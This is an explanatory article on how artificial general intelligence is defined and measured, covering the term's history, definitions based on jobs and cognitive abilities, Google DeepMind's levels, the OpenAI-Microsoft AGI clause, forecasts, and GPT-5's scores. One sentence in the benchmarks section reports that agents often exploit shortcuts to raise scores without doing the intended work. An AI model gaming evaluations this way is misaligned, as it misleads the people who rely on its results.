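# Where artificial general intelligence begins, and how current AI systems compare with a smart human employee

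## What "artificial general intelligence" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how close the match, and no single test is generally accepted. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by economically valuable work. Other definitions are based on the psychology of human abilities, or on how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar skill. These differences are large enough that in 2026 well-informed people could disagree about whether the same systems were already AGI.

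The contrasting term is narrow AI, meaning AI for one kind of task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays.

### From chess engines to agents

The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could only play chess. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues pointed out that people would have had to reprogram it substantially to apply its skill to another problem. Their other example is Watson, the IBM question-answering system that defeated two all-time champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011 but missed a question about Chicago's airports that any American frequent flier could have answered. To adapt Watson to insurance or call-centre work, engineers would have had to rewrite much of it and score new data by hand, which Adams and colleagues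 compared to performing brain surgery on a person for each new type of task.

A language model does not have to be modified for each new task. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable internal numbers. Its developers train it on text and other data to predict what comes next, then train it further to carry out tasks. The same network can draft a letter, translate a contract and find the bug in a program, and the user switches between these tasks by typing a different request.

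A model's context window is the text and data it can take into account at one time, typically the user's request, any attached documents and the conversation so far. The window has a maximum size. A fact outside it can affect the answer only if the model learned it in training or if other software retrieves it and adds it to the window.

A language model on its own turns an input into an output. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, the model might output an instruction to open a file. Ordinary software then opens the file and adds its contents to the context window, and the model produces the next instruction. This repeats until the task is finished or the system reaches a limit. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that computer scientists have disagreed about the meaning of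 "agent" since the 1970s. The big companies still define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A speaker at the World Science Festival described harnesses as classical programming, "loops and conditionals, python interpreters", and argued that much of the recent progress credited to bigger models came from harnesses instead. Even if that is only partly true, the same model can score differently in different harnesses, so a test result reflects both the model and its harness.

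Most such results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. To make comparisons fairer, Kapoor and colleagues built a common test harness in 2025 and used it to run agents on nine benchmarks, from web navigation to customer service. Lassiter and Bent note that the project also analyses the agents' logs automatically, because agents often exploit shortcuts that raise the score without doing the intended work. Even a score earned without shortcuts can mislead. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said of human exams that a machine that does well on the bar exam cannot necessarily do what a person with the same score could do.

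That gap is also why the old division into narrow and general AI fits today's models badly. A language model working as an agent is not narrow in the way Deep Blue was, but "general" suggests the kind of generality people have. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions usually do well on others, which is why exams and job interviews are useful. The same inference is much less reliable for language models. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, published in 2025, gave the then-standard example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions correctly but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". That example is now several generations of models old, and the failure may not persist. The broader pattern, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, is called a jagged profile. A system with this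 profile is both broad and uneven, so it fits neither category well.

### Where the term came from

The founders of AI research in the 1950s wanted machines with the broad range of human intelligence, but most of their successors settled for single tasks. The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and that are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They had to be able to replace people in work such as running a mine, piloting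 an airplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

Hardly anyone picked the phrase up. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since, as he told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He asked friends for something better and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, also explains why he passed over "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Its natural opposite is "weak AI", an unkind name for a machine that plays chess as well as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong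 AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. (Science News dates the term to the middle of the twentieth century, which is right for the idea; Goertzel knows of no use of the words before 1997.)

Goertzel and his colleague Bruce Klein then organised a workshop in 2006, and an annual conference followed from 2008. Goertzel said many researchers had hidden their interest in the subject because they feared for their reputations. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time but outside this group, told Scientific American that the new name served as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone not pursuing AGI was wasting their time, although some of that narrower work, including work on game-playing, later helped the whole field.

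A more basic objection concerns the word "general". Goertzel himself concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system solves some kinds of problems better than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines. She argues in Scientific American that cognitive abilities trade off against each other. For example, the flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor long-term planners. This is a fair objection to treating generality as a single quantity that a system either has or lacks. It is a weaker objection to the more modest reading, on which a system is general enough if it covers most of what some group of people can do. Anyone who uses that reading must still specify which people, and how much of what they do.

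### Two early tests

Before researchers defined general machine intelligence formally, they described it through lists of tasks and challenges. In 1970 the reporter Brad Darrach visited Shaky, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform and roll up to knock off a block. His *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Other researchers thought this timetable too optimistic, and several suggested fifteen years. The forecast failed, but the list is instructive because it mixes intellectual tasks with some that require a body, such as greasing a car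 and fighting, and one that requires colleagues, office politics.

The coffee test is more carefully specified. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had remarked that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. At a meeting in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap for AGI, one participant turned this remark into a test, and described it in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A robot stands at the door of an ordinary home whose owner has agreed to the trial but has no special knowledge of robots. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste and serve it in another room. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

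The proposer chose coffee partly for economic reasons. A team could program most of the skills by hand, but if it only wanted coffee, building a coffee maker into the robot would be far cheaper. Sending a robot into unfamiliar kitchens makes sense only if it can learn household chores in general. The proposer guessed that a ten-year-old, after a week of practice in various homes, would pass in the vast majority of houses.

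Both tests have a physical component that many later definitions lack. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots kept struggling to handle objects, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to whatever a person can do on a computer connected to the internet. The term stayed the same, but these changes made its definition considerably easier to meet.

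### The choices behind every definition

A definition of AGI has to settle six things, whether or not its author spells them out. One sentence can hold them all:

**A system counts as AGI if, on at least share *q* of the tasks in *T*, it matches percentile *p* of *H* with success rate *r* within budget *c*.**

This reference uses its own notation. *T* is the set of tasks, and *H* is the group of people the system is compared with. The required quality for each task is that of the work someone at percentile *p* of *H* produces. The system passes the task if at least a fraction *r* of its attempts reach that quality within *c*, the allowance of time, money and help. The overall test is whether the system passes at least a fraction *q* of the tasks in *T*.

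Minsky's list and the coffee test fill in the sentence very differently, and both leave blanks:

| Choice | Minsky's list | Coffee test |
|---|---|---|
| *T*, the tasks | Five examples, physical and social ones among them | Making coffee in an unfamiliar home |
| *H*, the comparison group | People in general | By implication, ten-year-olds with a week's practice |
| *p*, the percentile | The average | Not stated |
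| *q*, the share of tasks | Not stated | All of it, since there is one task |
| *r*, the success rate | Not stated | By implication, the vast majority of homes |
| *c*, the budget | Not stated | Questions allowed, physical help forbidden; no limit on time or money |

Much more recent work also leaves these terms unspecified. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on a scale that runs up to "superhuman". Scientific American noted that the proposal did not specify which tasks to use (*T*), how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one (*q*), or how to establish the human skill level for comparison (*H* and *p* together).

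Whether a system passes depends on how each letter is set. A dental receptionist's job, to use invented numbers, might consist of twenty tasks. Sixteen are done on the phone or at a computer, such as booking appointments, sending reminders and filing insurance claims. The other four require someone in the room, for instance to help a patient in a wheelchair through the door. A system that does only the sixteen desk tasks, but does them perfectly, covers 80 per cent of the job. It fails if *q* is 90 per cent, but if *T* includes only work at a computer or on the phone, it covers 100 per cent and passes. Counting hours instead of tasks would change the result again, because answering the phone might take up half the day but count as only one task.

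The comparison group matters as much. Most adults have never filed a dental insurance claim and would do it badly at first. So a system could match the median adult on every task and still be useless as a dental receptionist, a job for which the relevant *H* is working receptionists. Raising *p* from the middle of that group to its best members adds different requirements, such as remembering which patients are frightened of needles and booking them longer appointments.

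The success rate also matters. If the practice takes sixty bookings a day, 95 per cent success means three wrong bookings every day, and 99 per cent means about three in a five-day week. A benchmark might treat both scores as excellent, even though many more patients would turn up at the wrong hour at the lower rate.

The budget is the easiest part to overlook. A system that takes forty minutes to find a free slot has failed, however good the slot, because the caller has hung up. Any help the system gets also counts towards *c*, so if the dentist has to check every entry before it goes into the diary, her time is included and the system has not done the task alone.

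The schema's weakness is that it looks only at results. If the twenty tasks are known in advance, a company could pass without building general intelligence by writing twenty separate programs and a switch that selects the right one. Adams and colleagues saw this problem with long lists of tasks. They suggested using moderately broad families of tasks and drawing the setting from a wide class, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook, so that the builders cannot prepare for the exact case. For the receptionist, that would mean a practice the system had never seen, with its own diary software and difficult patients.

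## Definitions that use human work as the yardstick

A receptionist's job is a convenient test because her employer already knows what the work is, what it costs and when somebody is doing it badly. Several well-known definitions of AGI rely on existing standards for human work like these, although they leave different parts of the definition unspecified.

### The employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a founding researcher of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal that, to pass, AI programs must be able to perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". The fraction of these jobs they can do measures progress. Nilsson's sample jobs, listed in lecture slides, include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner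 and computer programmer. Since cleaning is on the list, *T*, the set of tasks, includes physical work.

*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranks the test as harder than Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes like other students and earns a degree.

The comparison group *H* is clearly the people who hold the jobs, but the percentile *p* is harder to determine. Employers usually ask for work good enough to keep the job, which is a lower standard than the median worker's performance. Most cleaners who perform below the median, for example, are not fired. Employers also use their own judgement to set the success rate and the budget.

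Nilsson's fraction avoids the need to choose a pass mark *q*, but somebody still has to decide what to count. If every job title counts once, convention planners count as much as cleaners, although far more people work as cleaners. The list of jobs also needs a fixed date. Once machines have taken over a job, people no longer ordinarily perform it, so a test that updated its list every year would keep dropping such jobs and might never show much progress.

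### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter, still on the company's website in August 2026, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In terms of the schema, "highly autonomous" limits the help a system may receive, which is part of the budget *c*, and "most" puts *q* above half. "Outperform" requires a system to do better than people, not just equal them. But "humans" could mean the people who do the work for a living or people in general, and the definition doesn't give a success rate.

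The bigger difficulty is that the economic value of work changes when machines start doing it. Suppose a law firm's clients spend £60 of every £100 on drafting and £40 on advice in person. A system that drafts better than the firm's lawyers outperforms people at 60 per cent of the work by value. Competition then brings the price of the same drafting down to £1. Clients now spend £41 in total, and drafting makes up about 2 per cent of it, so the system no longer outperforms people at most of the work by value, even though it drafts as well as before. To avoid this, the definition would need to fix prices at some date, which the charter does not do.

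*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from Google DeepMind, raises two other objections. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. And a system might be capable of valuable work but never produce that value because people don't let it do the work, for legal, ethical or social reasons. The second objection is fair against anyone who measures AGI by revenue or by jobs replaced. It is weaker against the charter's wording, because a company could show that a system outperforms people on samples of real work before selling it.

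It is also unclear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not intend to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

Readers also disagree about how strictly to interpret "most". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes the charter to mean that you would prefer to hire an AI over a person for almost any job, and he concludes that this is clearly not the case. He wrote this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, but more importantly, "almost any job" is much stricter than "most work". A system that was better than people at 60 per cent of all work by value would meet the charter's definition but not Todd's. On a page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI also uses a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

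### The drop-in remote worker

The plainest version of the smart-employee standard is the "drop-in remote worker", a term former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Todd describes this as an AI you can hire to do almost any remote job, including scientific research.

Here *T* contains whole jobs that people already do remotely. It excludes the dental receptionist's job, because somebody has to be there to help the patient in the wheelchair. Excluding the whole job is simpler than dividing it into desk tasks and physical tasks and arguing about the percentages. But limiting *T* to remote jobs also removes a large part of the economy from the test, so a system could pass without being able to clean a room.

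"Drop-in" suggests a limit on *c* that the other definitions lack. An employer gives a new remote employee an account, a manager and some time to settle in, but does not rebuild the company's software around her. An AI system that becomes useful only after a firm spends six months rewriting its procedures is valuable, but it is hardly a drop-in worker.

How good the worker has to be remains vague. Hiring depends on price as well as ability, so a firm might reasonably take on an AI bookkeeper that is worse than the median bookkeeper if it costs a twentieth as much. Todd's own version therefore requires the system to do most economically important remote tasks at or below the cost of a skilled person, excluding work whose value depends on a human doing it, such as certain kinds of art. Even at a fixed price, "almost any remote job, including scientific research" covers more than any one employee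 can do. Employers don't expect a bookkeeper to run a laboratory, for example.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues grade AI systems on a grid instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and the other is generality, the range of tasks it can do.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems | General systems |
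|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson; language models on short essays and simple coding | Not yet achieved |
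| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved; the name for this cell is artificial superintelligence |

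The placements are estimates from published descriptions and from the researchers' own experience with the systems. No common test lies behind them.

From Level 2 upwards, "skilled" means people who have the skill in question, so *H* changes with the task. Testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who can write English, and its Swahili translations with those of people who can translate Swahili. A good paralegal might be in the top third of paralegals but very bad at reading X-rays. If the test includes both paralegal work and reading X-rays, a Competent AGI would have to reach the middle of the skilled group in each. No human employee meets that standard across a wide range of professions, so a system could fall well short of Competent AGI and still be a good paralegal.

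The general column requires "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking. Morris and colleagues stress the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general but are not required. The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even where that makes automatic scoring difficult. The system must be able to do them, but it does not have to be deployed.

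Morris and colleagues do not fix *q*, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that a tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These two rules conflict when a system's abilities are uneven. A determined tester will nearly always find some ordinary task that such a system fails, so it may never qualify under the stricter second rule, even though it might already qualify under the percentage rule.

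The budget is unsettled on the human side too. Morris and colleagues ask whether the people in the comparison should have tools, including AI tools. They suggest that a test of a self-driving car should compare it with drivers who have modern driver assistance, since that is the realistic alternative. A commenter on Todd's essay similarly noted that mathematicians can do far more with pencil and paper than without, and still more with Mathematica, a program for doing mathematics. If the people in *H* have the latest AI tools, the required standard will rise with every new model.

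Google DeepMind rates autonomy separately from its AGI grid, on a six-step scale: no AI, tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI. A system that does superb work but needs a person's approval at every step could therefore be Exceptional AGI on Google DeepMind's grid without meeting OpenAI's definition.

"Levels of AGI" is less convincing when it places OpenAI's definition on its grid. It matches the definition with Level 4, the 99th percentile, and regards Level 2 as the best fit for most other definitions. But OpenAI's charter gives no percentile. If "outperform humans" means outperforming the typical worker, a system slightly above the median on most valuable work would be enough, and the definition would belong at Level 2.

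### What level current systems have

People often cite the levels as evidence that AI has not reached AGI. In the latest version of the paper, from September 2025, Morris and colleagues still rate frontier models, the most capable ones available, as Emerging AGI. Todd mentions this update when he argues that today's systems fall short of the Competent level. However, the passage with the rating still refers to September 2023, and the only changes the researchers list for the new version are to the title and the name of Level 4, which used to be "Virtuoso". The rating is therefore a judgement about models from 2023, and it is not evidence about the systems of 2026.

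Later work has not filled the gap. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that systems of around 2024 reach only the Emerging level on this scheme, but it repeats the original rating without retesting the systems. In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team that included three of the original researchers published a plan for measuring progress, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The team judged existing benchmarks insufficient and illustrated its method with three hypothetical systems. It also proposed comparing systems with a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, rather than with skilled practitioners. That sample would be much easier to match on specialised work, so a result from the new method could not be directly converted into a level on the old scheme.

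The grid has weaknesses that better tests would not fix. It has six levels of performance but only two categories of generality, narrow and general, so a system that handles forty kinds of task must be classed as one or the other. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades generality in steps instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that there is no procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The levels and benchmarks remain tied to Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose systems would be graded.

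### A contract that needed a line

A contract that transfers money when AGI arrives has to settle the question about *q* that researchers can leave open. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest partner, included a clause that depended on AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains that Microsoft stood to lose part of its rights to OpenAI's models and products if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

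The two companies reportedly dealt with this in their 2023 contract by tying AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. The claim comes from Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites TechCrunch's account of a report by the news site The Information. It is therefore third-hand, and the contract's exact wording could matter a good deal.

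A profit figure fills in none of the blanks in the schema, however precise it looks, because it involves no tasks and no comparison with people. A narrow system that discovered a few very profitable drugs might meet it. Profit also depends on things other than ability. If one company has a system that can do any desk job, it can charge nearly what the workers cost. If five companies have the same system, they will undercut each other until most of the profit is gone, though the system is as intelligent as before. And if the test was whether systems *could* generate the profit, accountants could not have settled it from past results, and the companies would have had to agree on a projection.

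When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in October 2025, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, whether or not AGI arrived first. They also agreed that an independent panel would decide when AGI had arrived. A panel is a sensible answer to the conflict of interest, but its members would still have needed to choose the tasks, the comparison group and everything else in the schema.

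They never had to do so. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms that removed both the clause and the panel. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are now capped, run until 2030 and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, though no longer exclusively, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI. Exame concluded that the concept now matters almost entirely as a narrative. OpenAI was still interested in AGI, however. *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* in The Indian Express reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles for pursuing AGI the day before the announcement. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that he personally thought AGI was here with GPT-6 Astra, no payment depended on whether he was right. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that he gave no definition.

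One promise still depends on the term AGI. In its charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply this, OpenAI would need both a definition of AGI and a forecast of when somebody will meet it.

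### How the wording moves the date

AGI forecasts vary enormously with the question asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing forecasts for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Language models did most of the drafting, and the researchers directed and checked it. The review's main example is a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that was not published in a journal until October 2025. The table adds the two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, with the dates the site listed in July 2026.

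| What has to happen | Who answered | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 |
| "Full automation of labor" | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 |
| "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system", with a robotics requirement | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | October 2032 |

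The first two rows are 69 years apart but come from the same survey, so differences in who was asked or when cannot explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues read full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, and adoption can take decades. But if the respondents were thinking only of what machines could do, the two dates should be close together, because a job is made up of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. In that case, much of the gap would reflect how people react to the words "task" and "labor" rather than their considered views about the technology.

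Such effects are plausible because people give different dates even when the questions use the same definition. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing changes the dates by ten to fifteen years. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which AGI is as likely as not, or for the chance of AGI by a given year. In principle, both questions measure the same belief, but people do not answer them consistently.

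The survey's 2047 and Metaculus's 2028 are based on different definitions, come from different groups, and were given about three years apart, at a time when opinions were changing fast. The gap between them therefore does not support the conclusion that AI researchers are more sceptical than amateur forecasters. In the one year since the previous survey, the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 13 years earlier, and their date for full automation had moved 48 years earlier. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus estimates went from about fifty years away to about five, counting from 2025. Some of the researchers who answered in 2023 might well give a much earlier date now.

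The two Metaculus questions make a better comparison, since they share a website, a date and probably many of the same forecasters. The stricter definition, which includes robotics, adds about four years to the forecast. That effect is far smaller than the one in the survey, perhaps because forecasters who expect rapid progress also expect systems to pass several thresholds in quick succession.

Much disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They disagree about whether larger versions of current methods will be enough, how fast businesses will adopt the results, and how much AI will speed up its own development. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. A sceptic can accept their definition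 and still reject that forecast because she expects current methods to stall.

Some forecasters have responded by replacing the general term with a specific kind of work. AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts an "Automated Coder", a system that could replace all the software engineers on a project to build AGI. Todd suggests a similar milestone for AI research. His test is whether progress would slow down more if a project stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. He puts the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at about 25 per cent. The test would be hard to run, but unlike most forecasts of AGI, it specifies the comparison group, the work and the result that would count.

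## Scoring AI against the mental abilities of an educated adult

A definition of AGI based on work has to specify which jobs count and what they are worth. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) avoided both questions by testing mental abilities instead. They call a system AGI if it "can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems out of 100, and only a full 100 counts as AGI. The test excludes physical skills, and the group says the score does not directly predict how much work a system could take over. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models.

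### The theory behind the score

People's scores on some pairs of mental tests are more closely correlated than their scores on others. Someone's vocabulary probably predicts her knowledge of history better than her reaction time. Psychologists study these patterns with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying quantities that would explain why many people's scores on many tests rise and fall together.

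The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises more than a century of such studies and arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as processing speed and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top layer is a single general factor, *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one test to do well on the others.

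Hendrycks and colleagues call this theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. One of them, Kevin McGrew, has spent years developing it, so their judgment is hardly neutral, and their paper cites published criticism of the theory. But nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one to one have drawn on it since the late 1990s or 2000s, so the group had many established tests to adapt.

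### How the tests work

The framework has ten domains, each worth 10 points. It divides each domain's points among narrower abilities, and the AGI score is the sum of the points a system earns.

Some of the tests are ordinary exams. In science, a system can get full marks by earning the top grade in two subjects on the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. Others come from psychology, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes and supplies the missing piece. Hendrycks and colleagues used private sets of these puzzles, so that no model could have seen the answers, and presented them as both pictures and verbal descriptions. For each version, a system gets no points for a score below the human median, one point for a score between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points for a score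 above that.

Tests of long-term memory storage needed more adaptation. A tester might teach the system a named cipher, introduce it to several faces and names, or give it a new 3,000-word story. After the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience, the tester asks about the material in a new session, where it is no longer in the context window.

Many of the tests are all or nothing. A system earns four points for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements, only if its hallucination rate is below 5 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A model that cut its rate from 30 per cent to 6 per cent would still earn none of the four points.

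The weights are also crude. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which a tester might check by asking the system to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. Most employers would care more about planning. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that reasoning about new problems predicts people's other abilities well but may not predict an AI's. They therefore gave the ten domains equal weight, but accept that other weights could be reasonable.

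The comparison group, *H*, is also less ordinary than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require a 90th-percentile result on Raven's matrices, some multivariable calculus and a sense of rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree, so many good employees would score below 100.

The framework is a list of tasks with examples and some pass marks, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system with it, and different graders may reach different totals.

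### From 27 to 57

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain has a maximum of 10 points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
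| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain comes from sight and hearing. GPT-4, as tested, could not handle images or sound, so it scored zero in both. Reasoning contributed another seven points and mathematics six.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, because a conversation doesn't normally change the internal numbers a model learned in training. The framework treats the context window as working memory, so even a very large one earns no points for storage. The rules ban external tools, such as internet search, during the memory tests. They don't specify whether notes that a harness saves in a file count as a tool, and the answer could greatly affect a current agent's score.

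The score of 57 is for GPT-5, which is no longer a current system. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Todd guesses, without testing it, that GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness would do better, especially on memory, but he doubts it would get full marks in every domain.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) is a better guide to what might have changed. The essay is by one of the 33 authors and a contributor to AI Frontiers, which published it. They sorted GPT-5's gaps by the size of the advance needed to close them, and concluded that ordinary engineering would probably close all but one. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, GPT-5 scored 70.8 per cent, compared with 43.8 for a model from the previous year and 88.9 for the average person. They thought the remaining gap, memory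 storage, would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.

Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A model could score above 95 while missing nearly half the points for memory storage, so his forecast doesn't require that problem to be solved completely.

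### What an average hides

A system that scores 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. A second system that scores 90 per cent in every domain gets 90 by both methods. An employer could tell the two systems apart even though their ordinary averages are the same. If the missing domain were memory storage, for example, the first system could work as a receptionist and handle every call perfectly, but it would not remember any of the patients the next morning.

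Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same problem themselves. They say a system that scored 90 but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the total instead. He uses a family of averages in which a number *k* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

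**M(k) = ((s₁ᵏ + s₂ᵏ + … + s₁₀ᵏ) / 10)^(1/k)**

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores. M(*k*) is the ordinary average when *k* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *k* approaches 0. When *k* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates M(*k*) for all values of *k* from −1 to 1 and uses the average height of the resulting curve as his coherence score.

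GPT-5's score falls from 58 at *k* = 1 to 50 at *k* = 0.5, 16 at *k* = 0, and nearly zero at *k* = −0.5 and *k* = −1. The 58 is Fourati's starting total, which is one point higher than the current 57. GPT-5's coherence score is 24, compared with 7 for GPT-4.

However, these numbers depend heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16 because he replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. With one billionth instead, the geometric mean would be about 8, and with one hundredth it would be about 39.

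The coherence score has the same weakness. If GPT-5 had scored 1 per cent on memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary average would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would have risen from 24 to about 36. Fourati suggests treating the tiny number as the smallest competence a test can detect. In this framework that is one point out of ten, which would give GPT-5 a coherence score a little under 50. Most of the apparent drop from 58 to 24 therefore comes from how the formula treats a single zero, which is important but already visible in the table.

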